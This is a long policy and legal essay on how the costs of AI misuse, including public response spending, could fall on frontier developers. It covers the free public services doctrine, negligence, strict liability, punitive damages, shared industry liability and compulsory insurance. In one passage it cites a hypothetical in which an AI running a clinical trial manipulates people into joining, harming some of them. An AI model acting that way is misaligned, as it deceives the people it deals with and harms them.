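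Khan's remarks on resilience bear more directly on who should pay the epidemiologists than that criticism does, since it is mainly about which harms the law should cover. Existing agencies could carry out specific investments with ordinary appropriations. But OpenAI's goal of making defenses grow faster than offensive capabilities has no measure, so nobody could check whether the government had met it. Khan adds that offense may move faster in parts of biology. In that case, a promise to keep up would leave taxpayers with a bill that depended partly on what developers chose to release.

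### The free public services doctrine

American courts dealt with a similar question long before AI. Under the free public services doctrine, which judges developed, a government can't recover the cost of public services from a wrongdoer unless a statute allows it. The wrongdoer must still compensate private victims.

The best-known case is the Ninth Circuit's *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Ry. Co.* (1983). On March 31, 1981, four tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The fire department evacuated people as far as a mile away in case the gas leaked or exploded. The city spent $41,954.81 on overtime, emergency equipment, medical staff and food for the evacuees, and sued the railway for the money.

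The court ruled for the railway. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the city already had "a fair and sensible system" for spreading the cost, because all its taxpayers shared it. Businesses and their insurers had come to expect this, and a new kind of liability would upset their plans. The ruling was the same whether the railway had been negligent or had engaged in an activity so hazardous that it might be liable without negligence.

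Kennedy also considered the argument, which he traced partly to Coase, that costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The railway could take more safety measures and adjust its rates, while the city could adjust its taxes. But even if the court had known which of them could avoid the costs more cheaply, it would have left the decision to the legislature because it concerned public money. Arizona's governments were paying the bills, so they would have known about the problem without a court ruling.

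The Wyoming Supreme Court adopted the same rule in *State of Wyoming v. Black Hills Power, Inc* (2015), after a much more expensive emergency. A 2012 wildfire, allegedly started by a Black Hills Power transmission line, burned more than 61,000 acres. The state said it had spent about $5.2 million fighting the fire. The court held that Wyoming couldn't generally recover that money from the company. It pointed out that the legislature had made railroads pay for fighting the fires they cause, which suggested that legislators expected taxes and fees to cover other fires.

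But Wyoming could still claim the cost of protecting its own land, which made up nearly 10,000 of the burned acres. Courts allow this because a government protecting its own property is acting like any other owner. They also let governments recover the cost of removing a public nuisance, such as pollution in a city's drinking water. Both exceptions could matter for AI. If an attacker used a model to break into a government department's network, the department could argue that it had spent money to protect its own property. It would still have to show that the developer was legally at fault.

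Guttel and Porat explain that a few courts have narrowed the rule further, holding that it applies only to a single occurrence and not to repeated misconduct. A developer that sold the same model every day with an inadequate safeguard would be more like the gun manufacturers that several cities sued over a continuing pattern of sales than like a railway after one derailment. Local governments have also passed their own rules, and by 2010 cities in at least 26 states were charging for some police or fire services, though 12 states restricted such charges between 2007 and 2011.

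### Whether the rule subsidizes wrongdoers

Lytton (2002), in *Should Government Be Allowed to Recover the Costs of Public Services*, called for an end to the doctrine, which he saw as a subsidy to wrongdoers. If a careless driver pays for the other car but not for the police who direct traffic around the wreck, careless driving costs him less than it costs everyone else. Lytton added that taxpayers must replace the resources a wrongdoer uses up, and that the public also bears a crowding cost while those resources are unavailable for other purposes.

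Lytton also thought the courts had reasoned in a circle. In one Louisiana case, a city spent $38,000 on a fire at a fuel plant. The court held that the companies involved owed the city no duty to prevent that expense, because fighting fires was the city's job. In Lytton's view, this amounted to saying that the city couldn't recover its costs because it had a duty not to recover them. He also rejected the courts' claim to be leaving policy to legislatures, since judges had made the rule.

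Krauss (2007) replied in *Public Services Meet Private Law* that the rule merely applies the ordinary requirements of tort law. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed him a duty, broke it and thereby caused a loss for which the law gives damages. Krauss illustrates the limits with an imaginary plane that crashes into a zoo. The operator's estate must pay for the passenger's death and the damage to the zoo. Tort law has to limit liability at some point, so the estate needn't pay for other losses that follow from the crash, such as the police officers' overtime or the losses of a factory worker whose employer closes because the city raised property taxes after the zoo's visitors stopped coming.

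The line has fallen in much the same place in real cases. When an Air Florida jet hit a bridge in Washington, the airline agreed to pay for the bridge, but the courts rejected the city's claim for the rescue and the removal of the wreckage. Protesters who occupied a nuclear construction site in California didn't have to pay for police overtime, even though they had hoped to cause it. Krauss says nobody owes the government a duty to avoid using its services, except perhaps a duty not to call on them maliciously. He fears that without this rule, governments could bill careless smokers or seek to recover the cost of special education for children whose medical problems were preventable.

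Krauss's argument about causation bears most directly on AI misuse. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the legal link between a company and the harm. He cites a case in which a motorist was murdered after a tire failure left her stranded. The court held that the tire and car makers were not liable for her death, even if the tire was defective. A developer would make the same argument if an attacker used its model to do harm. OpenAI couldn't make that argument about the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because no outside criminal came between its test and the damage.

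Krauss and Lytton also disagree about the roles of courts and legislatures. Krauss regards judges' repeal of the doctrine as legislation from the bench, but he accepts that a legislature may replace tort law with public rules. His case against a levy is therefore much weaker than his case against a lawsuit. Lytton is still right that police overtime is a real cost of the crash and that the wrongdoer doesn't pay it, even if Krauss is right that courts shouldn't collect it.

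### What reimbursement leaves out

Guttel and Porat agree with Lytton that the usual arguments for the doctrine are weak, but think billing wrongdoers for public services can make matters worse. They make three claims about reimbursement: what it measures, how it affects the agencies that collect it, and when a government should charge it.

Their claim about measurement rests on an example with two factories. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a natural fire that would do 100 units of damage to each. Factory A can protect itself with a fire retardant for 7 units a year, but Factory B has no worthwhile precaution. The fire department can save only one factory, at a cost of 20, and chooses at random if both need help. Factory A should buy the retardant, because the firefighters would then be free to save B.

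Without the retardant, A faces a 5 percent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 5. It also has a 5 percent chance of being the factory that the firefighters save. Its expected bill for being saved is 1 (5 percent of 20) if it must repay the firefighters' costs, or 5 (5 percent of 100) if it must pay for B's loss instead.

| What Factory A must pay if the firefighters save it | A's expected yearly cost without the retardant | Does A spend 7 on the retardant? |
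|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | No |
| The fire department's costs | 6 | No |
| Factory B's loss | 10 | Yes |

Repaying the fire department doesn't change A's decision. The trucks would have gone out anyway to save B, so A's carelessness doesn't add to the department's expenses. It leaves B without a rescue, which is a crowding cost. A developer that repaid only a cyber-response team's expenses would leave the same kind of cost unpaid.

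Guttel and Porat argue that reimbursement would lead public agencies to favor people who can pay. A fire station that could bill the people it rescued would have a reason to put more trucks in a rich neighborhood than in a poor one. The rich might then take fewer precautions, because help would be close and the bill would cover only part of the harm. The station might also prefer careless residents to careful ones if only the careless had to pay. Guttel and Porat consider this worse than the weak incentives that free services create.

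They would therefore charge before any harm occurs, for instance by requiring insurance. Careless people would then pay more whether or not an emergency followed, so they would still have a reason to take care. The fire station would collect nothing extra for choosing one rescue over another, so the charge would give it no reason to discriminate.

### Applying these reasons to a few rich companies

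The courts' argument about spreading costs is weaker for frontier developers than it was for a small-town homeowner. A developer with many customers can spread a cost through its prices, as Kennedy recognized that the railway could. There are also few such companies, so a government would have few bills to send. But a severe pandemic could cost more than even a very rich company could pay. General taxation would then have to cover the rest, no matter who was legally responsible for the first few billion dollars.

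Settled expectations are also a weak argument against charging developers. They may not expect a bill today, but a legislature can announce a charge in advance and give them time to plan for it. Kennedy's point that decisions about public money belong to the legislature is a reason for courts to be cautious about creating a new liability for AI companies, but it doesn't protect the companies from a tax that the legislature enacts.

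Wealth alone is a poor reason to single out AI developers for a charge. Krauss accuses the doctrine's critics of a general distrust of corporations, and a government that charged AI companies simply because they were rich would invite the same complaint. It could instead raise money from all rich companies through an ordinary corporate tax. To justify a special charge on developers, the government would need evidence that they add to the need for defenses. It should also be able to explain why it doesn't charge makers of laboratory equipment, who may also make an attacker's work easier.

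The favoritism that worries Guttel and Porat would take a different form with AI, because the developer would pay but someone else would usually need the help. A response team that depended on reimbursement might give priority to a victim whose attacker had used a rich company's model over one attacked with a free model or without AI, whose case would bring in no money. The team might also spend time tracing the model when it should be restoring computers. Disease surveillance leaves less room for favoritism because the same sewage sample can reveal a natural virus or an engineered one. Guttel and Porat accept that their concern is weaker when an agency can't choose whom to serve.

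Bills for individual incidents could also discourage developers from calling for help. Guttel and Porat dismiss this worry in most cases, because a homeowner whose house is on fire gains more from the fire department than its services cost. But a developer that notices a customer planning an attack on strangers may have little property at risk, so the prospect of a large bill would give it a financial reason not to report the customer. A charge that didn't depend on reported incidents would remove that reason.

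## Making developers liable for harm and for public response costs

The prospect of a lawsuit can make a developer more careful before any harm occurs, though the lawsuit itself comes only afterward. Liability also requires no new agency or tax. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes tort law, which lets people sue for compensation for wrongs, as America's default way of governing frontier AI. Most tort law is state law, so a claim that succeeds in one state may fail in another. Ball expects courts to work out the details case by case unless legislatures act first.

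### What a claimant has to prove

The usual claim is for negligence. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage the law compensates. Each of these is harder to prove when someone else has misused the model.

The first dispute is over whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. People generally owe others reasonable care when their own activity creates a risk of physical harm, but they rarely have a duty to control a stranger. A victim would argue that the developer created the risk by releasing the model. The developer would answer that it is really being blamed for failing to police a customer.

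To decide whether there was a breach, American lawyers often start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if it turns down a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the earlier invented example, a $110 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If a court counts only the victims' losses of $20 billion, the safeguard prevents $100 million a year in expected harm, and the developer was right to refuse it. If the court also counts the state's $5 billion response, the figure rises to $125 million, and the refusal was careless. Leaving out public spending can therefore lower the standard of care as well as the damages.

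Courts seldom make such calculations, and usually ask whether the defendant skipped a recognized precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a developer that did the standard training and testing would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

The claimant must then show that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had taken care. The safeguard in the example stops half of all attacks. Without evidence about the particular attack, the chance that the safeguard would have stopped it is exactly 50%, and the claimant loses because the chance must be above 50%. Records of the attacker's conversations with the model might provide that evidence, for instance by showing that a missing filter would have blocked a crucial request. But the developer holds those records,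 and there may be none if the attacker ran a downloaded model on his own computer.

Finally, courts award compensation more readily for death, injury and damaged property than for purely financial losses. A shop that lost a week's sales because a cyberattack cut off its electricity might recover nothing. The free public services doctrine is a further obstacle for public agencies.

### When a criminal intervenes

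Even a careless developer may escape liability if a court decides that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. The case Krauss cites, in which a motorist was murdered after a tire failure, is one example. A closer parallel is *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim and held that the bombers' crime, not the sale of the fertilizer, was the legal cause of the deaths.

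But a crime doesn't normally break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability for a break-in just because it was a crime. In 2003, a federal judge in New York used similar reasoning when he let victims of the September 11 attacks pursue claims against airlines and Boeing. Airport checkpoints and cockpit doors exist partly to stop hijackers, so the companies could have foreseen what might happen if they failed.

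Like the fertilizer company, a frontier developer sells something with many lawful uses, and like the airlines, it has taken on the job of stopping a particular kind of criminal. A developer whose published framework names biological and cyber misuse as dangers would struggle to persuade a judge that it couldn't foresee them.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, has proposed a way to assign responsibility without overlooking decisions made before the user acted. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he would trace responsibility through the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care the developer took afterward. This would help a court organize the evidence, but the court would still have to decide how much to blame the developer when a user chose to commit murder.

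### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants them to treat frontier AI development the same way.

One of his reasons is that courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether a defendant should have engaged in an activity at all. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed to make the trip or to drive such a large car. Similarly, a court might examine a developer's filters without asking whether the developer should have released the model.

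In the earlier example, customers value a model at $230 million a year, but it costs society $235 million even with the safeguard. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, the developer buys the $110 million safeguard and owes nothing for attacks that still succeed. It keeps $120 million, so it releases the model. A developer strictly liable for all the harm would not release it.

Weil argues that strict liability wouldn't slow AI much when its benefits exceed its risks, because customers would pay higher prices to cover the expected damages. This is too optimistic where the benefits go to people who aren't customers, as with the unpriced medical research in the earlier example.

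Weil and Anthropic disagreed about this choice in 2024, during a debate over a California AI bill. Anthropic told legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practices may be inadequate in a field that hasn't solved its main technical problems. A developer that knows its safeguards are the best available but don't work well would have little legal reason to wait.

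The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have information about the relevant design, training and safety decisions. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, but they would still need evidence of which model the attacker used and what it contributed.

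Courts might not classify frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they do blasting with dynamite, because they usually reserve that category for uncommon activities. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them every day, and a judge could reasonably base the decision on either fact.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill published in July, would have American state legislatures declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, property damage above $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and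 property damage can be added up over 12 months, so a series of smaller attacks could count.

If one developer built on another's model, a victim could collect the full amount from either, and the two would then split the cost according to how much each had contributed. Companies that only use, host or resell a model would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to shift their liability to these companies. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those involving modified versions. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and a state's attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if critical infrastructure was involved.

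The bill deals less clearly with deliberate misuse. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, but the bill doesn't rule out a user's crime as a defense, and the model must still have "caused" the harm. Judges could look to *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), in which thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable for the damage to surrounding buildings, because the danger of an explosion was the reason for strict liability. A developer would reply that stored explosives only have to be set off, while an attacker using a model must still plan the attack, find materials and carry it out. A legislature that wanted the bill to cover misuse would do better to say so than to leave judges to choose between the precedents involving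 the explosives store and the fertilizer company.

### Damages that a developer can't pay

Strict liability gives a developer the right incentive only if it can pay the damages. In a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem", the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what happens when a liable party can't pay. A company that could lose at most $10 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster as to prevent a $100 billion one.

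Suppose the developer in the example is strictly liable for the full $25 billion cost of an attack, including the state's response, but courts can collect only $10 billion. The safeguard then saves the developer 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. That is less than half the safeguard's price, so the developer doesn't buy it. Courts would have to be able to collect at least $22 billion for the savings to cover the price.

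Shavell found that a negligence rule can preserve more of the incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a careful defendant owes nothing. In the example, a developer without the safeguard would expect to pay 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, and a developer with it would pay nothing. A developer would buy the safeguard if courts could collect $11 billion, half the amount needed under strict liability. But this advantage disappears if courts make a careless developer pay only when there is proof that the safeguard would have stopped the attack.

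The sums at stake could be far larger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. Google and Meta could pay much more than $10 billion, but no company could cover the cost of a pandemic.

One response is to make developers prove in advance that they could pay, usually by carrying insurance. Another is Weil's proposal to charge developers for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, and a third is Friedman's proposal to make the rest of the industry cover what a developer could not pay.

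### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do something worse. Weil would make the responsible company pay for that risk too, before a disaster that could leave it without the money or leave no court to order payment.

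In the example, an attack costs $25 billion and courts can collect only $10 billion, which leaves $15 billion unpaid. At a 1 percent yearly chance, the unpaid harm averages $150 million a year. If near misses happen ten times as often as attacks, or about once every ten years, punitive damages of $1.5 billion for each near miss would make the developer's expected payments equal the expected harm. If near misses were only as common as attacks, each award would have to be $15 billion, which the developer couldn't pay.

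Weil acknowledges this limit. He calculates that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but that with only ten they probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks. For punitive damages to cover a $16 trillion pandemic, a developer with $10 billion to lose would need about 1,600 warning shots for every such pandemic. That many may well precede a disaster in computer security, where attacks are frequent, but this seems much less likely with engineered pathogens, because the first successful attack might also be the worst.

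American courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for a risk that a careful company couldn't eliminate. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, the usual limit would be below $500 million, less than a third of the award needed in the example. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't easily remove the constitutional limit.

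Liability also depends on somebody suing. The July intrusion at Hugging Face did limited harm but showed that much greater harm was possible, so it is the sort of case Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face didn't sue. A company that depends on AI developers for business may often prefer to settle quietly, and the public would then lose the benefit of a punitive award.

### Making the industry cover the shortfall

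Friedman models his proposal on state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the policyholders of one that has failed. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

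In the example, the developer responsible would pay $10 billion and its competitors the remaining $15 billion. The safeguard would still save the developer only $50 million a year, but it would save its competitors a total of 0.005 × $15 billion, or $75 million. Together, the companies would save $125 million by spending $110 million, so the competitors would have good reason to press the developer to buy the safeguard, or even to contribute $60 million toward it.

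This works only if the damages include the cost of the state's response. If the developer were liable only for victims' losses, its competitors would cover $10 billion and save $50 million. The whole industry would then save $100 million, and nobody would have a financial reason to make sure the developer bought the safeguard.

Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools, agree on practices and outside audits, and perhaps insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Such agreements among competitors may break antitrust law, so he suggests the statute could include an exemption. He also sees an advantage in leaving the details to the companies, which know more than regulators and can act faster.

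A company might take more risks if its competitors share the bill. Friedman's simplest solution is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. He is unsure about this, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner. He also considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, and suggests that the competitors' payments could be loans that the responsible company must repay.

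His formula seems a weaker part of the plan. Computing power and revenue measure a developer's size, not how careful it is. A company that spent $110 million on vetting customers better would owe the same share as before. To reward that spending, the formula would have to include the quality of safeguards, which outsiders find hard to judge. Careful companies might also have little influence over a reckless newcomer, and none over a foreign developer that the scheme couldn't reach.

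Friedman accepts that his scheme depends on the underlying liability law. If courts rarely hold developers liable, there will be few unpaid damages to share. The difficulty of proving duty and causation therefore matters as much to his proposal as it does to an ordinary lawsuit.

### The case for limiting developers' liability

Ball doubts that lawsuits put a sensible price on harm. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they establish few facts and set few precedents. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive only about half of the money that tort cases produce, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines pays them about 85 percent of its money. Ball adds that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, day care providers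 and town governments to buy insurance.

Ball proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. The government would oversee the certifiers to prevent them from competing by lowering their standards. Ball argues that a private certifier could keep up with the technology, while a government regulator would probably lack money, technical skill and the companies' trust.

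The trade could benefit society if certification required the right safeguards, because developers would face an inspection before a disaster instead of an uncertain lawsuit after it. But victims of misuse would lose their claim against the only defendant likely to have money, and the state would still pay for the response.

Ball's plan also depends on the liability it would remove, because the weaker the threat of lawsuits, the less his certifiers could demand of developers. Suppose certification requires the $110 million safeguard. A developer that expects to pay $200 million a year in damages without the safeguard would save money by joining. But if courts can collect only $10 billion after an attack, the developer expects to pay at most $100 million a year, and certification isn't worth the cost unless it also reassures customers or investors.

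Congress has limited liability for misuse before, in a 2005 law that protects gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Weil thinks AI is different, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas developers can at least try to build a model that helps a biologist and refuses a terrorist.

He also describes several weaknesses in his approach. Developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules, and victims may be unable to collect from a foreign company with no local assets. Liability is also a poor way to fund public goods such as disease surveillance, because a developer that paid for better surveillance to reduce its own damages would share the benefit with all its competitors.

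### Recovering what public bodies spend

Legislatures can override the free public services doctrine by statute, and Congress has done so for pollution. Under the Superfund law of 1980, federal and state governments can clean up hazardous waste and recover the cost from the site's current owner, those who owned it when the waste was dumped, and companies that sent or carried the waste there. The government doesn't have to prove negligence, and it can often recover the full cost from any one of these parties.

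The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, comes closer to what an AI law would need. The party responsible for a spill must pay to remove the oil. States and local governments can also recover the net cost of extra public services, including protection against fire and health hazards. A city can charge for the extra firefighter shifts the spill required, but not for the fire department it already had. The law caps liability in many cases, but removes the cap if the responsible party was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

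Either law would need changes before it could serve as a template for AI. Both excuse a defendant that took due care if a third party alone caused the damage, though generally not if that third party had a relevant contract with the defendant. An attacker who subscribed to an AI service accepted the developer's terms, unlike one who stole the model, and legislators would have to decide whether that difference should matter. They would also need a way to trace an attack to a model, which is harder than tracing an oil slick to a tanker.

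This kind of cost recovery pays for responding to an emergency but not for much of the preparation. If a health department buys sequencing machines years before an attack, it cannot bill a developer for them, because no incident has happened yet.

Governments have also recovered large sums without such a clear statute. In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette companies over the public cost of treating smokers. Florida passed a law in 1994 to make its claim easier. In 1998, the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. Because the cases settled, courts never had to decide whether most of the states' claims were sound.

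States and thousands of local governments later sued companies that made, distributed and sold opioids, often for creating a public nuisance. Settlements came to more than $50 billion, but the governments had mixed results in court. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that public nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, had by then filed for bankruptcy and couldn't pay the governments' claims in full.

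Governments that sued tobacco and opioid companies could point to years of sales, damaging internal documents, and harm in the medical records of millions of people. A government suing over a single engineered outbreak would have no such pattern to show. It would have a better chance of winning a suit over frequent, smaller cyberattacks if it could show that a developer had kept selling a model after learning how criminals were using it.

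The main proposals for AI liability do little to cover response costs. The Future of Life Institute's model bill lets any person who suffers catastrophic harm sue, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties and "other appropriate relief." A state might argue that this phrase includes its emergency spending, but no clause in the bill provides for that, and the penalties are not tied to what a state spends. Friedman's scheme would divide whatever damages the underlying law awarded, so it would include response costs only if another statute did. A legislature could add response costs to either proposal by copying the Oil Pollution Act's provision on extra public services.

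### The law in late 2026

States have so far focused on making developers disclose and report risks. Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules from late November, describes California's law, in force since January, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared template an effective national standard. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency enforce SB 315, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law gives victims no right to sue. Victims could still try to use a developer's published framework in a negligence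 case, as evidence of the precautions the developer considered reasonable.

Illinois legislators also considered a bill that would have reduced developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Unlike Ball's plan, the bill did not require an independent body to certify a heightened standard of care in exchange for this protection. A developer that had published both documents would owe victims nothing for critical harms caused by carelessness, so the safeguard in the example would not reduce its liability costs.

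In April, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported, citing Wired, that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. Two months later, OpenAI's blueprint for federal law opposed blanket exemptions from liability. The two positions are compatible only if publishing the documents and avoiding recklessness are enough to earn an exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, which also quotes the lawyer Elena Gurevich calling it "a safe harbor." On May 22, the last deadline set for the bill, the Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee.

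Other proposals would make lawsuits easier. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) notes that courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product. This matters because manufacturers can be liable for defective products without proof of negligence. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the act would create a federal product liability claim against both developers and companies that deploy AI.

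Tam reports that the congressional proposals for mandatory frontier AI safety rules had not become law by late November. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), they will probably struggle to pass such rules, partly because President Trump opposes measures that might hinder the industry. Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. It would let the government ask a judge to stop a release that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in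 the country's rules for AI.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal from November, would have government agencies set hazard levels for models and place federal examiners inside the leading companies. It argues that courts are less certain how to determine liability when no common safety standards exist. Its hazard scale could help a victim of any attack show what a careful developer should have done. But it provides for civil liability only for military and intelligence systems, where contractors could have to pay if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented what their systems could do. A hospital attacked by a criminal using a commercial model would gain no new claim, and neither would the public agency that helped it recover.

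## Requiring developers to carry insurance

Massachusetts began requiring drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, and nearly every other American state followed. Few drivers could pay for a stranger's spinal injury from their savings, so the law makes them show in advance that an insurer will. Companies that run nuclear power stations have a similar duty.

No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois require disclosure instead. The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems in 2020, but the European Commission left it out of the liability directive it drafted in 2022 and later withdrew. The closest existing rules are for vehicles. California, for example, requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

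Supporters of a wider requirement want insurance to cover court judgments that a developer couldn't pay itself. They also want developers to pay a yearly premium, before any attack, based on how dangerous their models are.

### How a premium prices a rare loss

A liability insurer charges a yearly premium and agrees to pay, up to a limit, what its policyholder owes other people for harming them. A fair premium equals the chance of a claim that year multiplied by the size of the claim. Real premiums are higher because the insurer must also pay staff and hold reserves, but the fair premium is enough to explain the incentive that insurance creates.

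In the earlier invented example, a model creates a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that costs victims $20 billion and the state $5 billion, and a $110 million safeguard halves that chance. If the developer is liable for the whole cost, its fair premium is 0.01 × $25 billion, or $250 million a year. The safeguard cuts that premium to $125 million, which saves the developer more than the safeguard costs. If the policy covers only victims' claims, the safeguard cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer is better off without it.

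Insurance has the same gaps as liability law, because a developer that is liable to nobody has nothing to insure. Its premium would be close to zero however dangerous its model was. If victims and the state could collect after only one attack in ten, the premium would be $25 million and the safeguard would save the developer $12.5 million. Under the free public services doctrine, a policy would cover the state's $5 billion only if a statute let the state claim it.

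Insurance can also make a policyholder less careful, because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer can counter it by charging less to a developer that buys the safeguard, but only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard works. The table assumes that the developer is liable to both victims and the state.

| Developer's position | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $110 million? |
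|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $25 billion | $125 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, able to pay $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| Fully insured, premium reflects the safeguard | $125 million | Yes |
| Fully insured, premium ignores the safeguard | $0 | No |

Requiring insurance would lead a developer with $10 billion to make better decisions if its insurer were good at judging safeguards, but it would lead a very rich developer to make worse decisions if its insurer were not good at judging them.

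### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors because claims against them might be ruinous and insurers wouldn't sell them enough cover. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065.

Each large nuclear plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors and a small surcharge allowed by law, the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that. If an accident is serious enough, they give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

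The federal government originally promised to pay up to $500 million. In 1975, Congress began to replace that promise with shared payments from the operators. Congress now promises only to consider what further help victims need if the $16 billion runs out.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapted this model to AI. A frontier developer would be liable, without proof of fault, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

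Making only one company liable lets insurers offer it more cover. If victims could also sue the cloud provider and the business that deployed the model, insurers would have to set money aside for several lawsuits over the same disaster. The cap on liability keeps the premium affordable. Trout adds that the most successful developer may well be the one that most underestimates the danger, and it would have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate.

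Trout thinks that a cap much above about $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less business, not to take more care. But sometimes developers should do less business. In an earlier example, customers valued a model at $230 million a year, but it cost society $235 million even with the safeguard. A cap that keeps premiums low could let a developer release such a model.

The nuclear comparison also fits accidents better than crimes. Trout's definition of strict liability removes most defenses based on the developer's care or the victim's conduct, but a statute would still have to settle whether a developer could avoid liability by blaming the criminal who misused its model.

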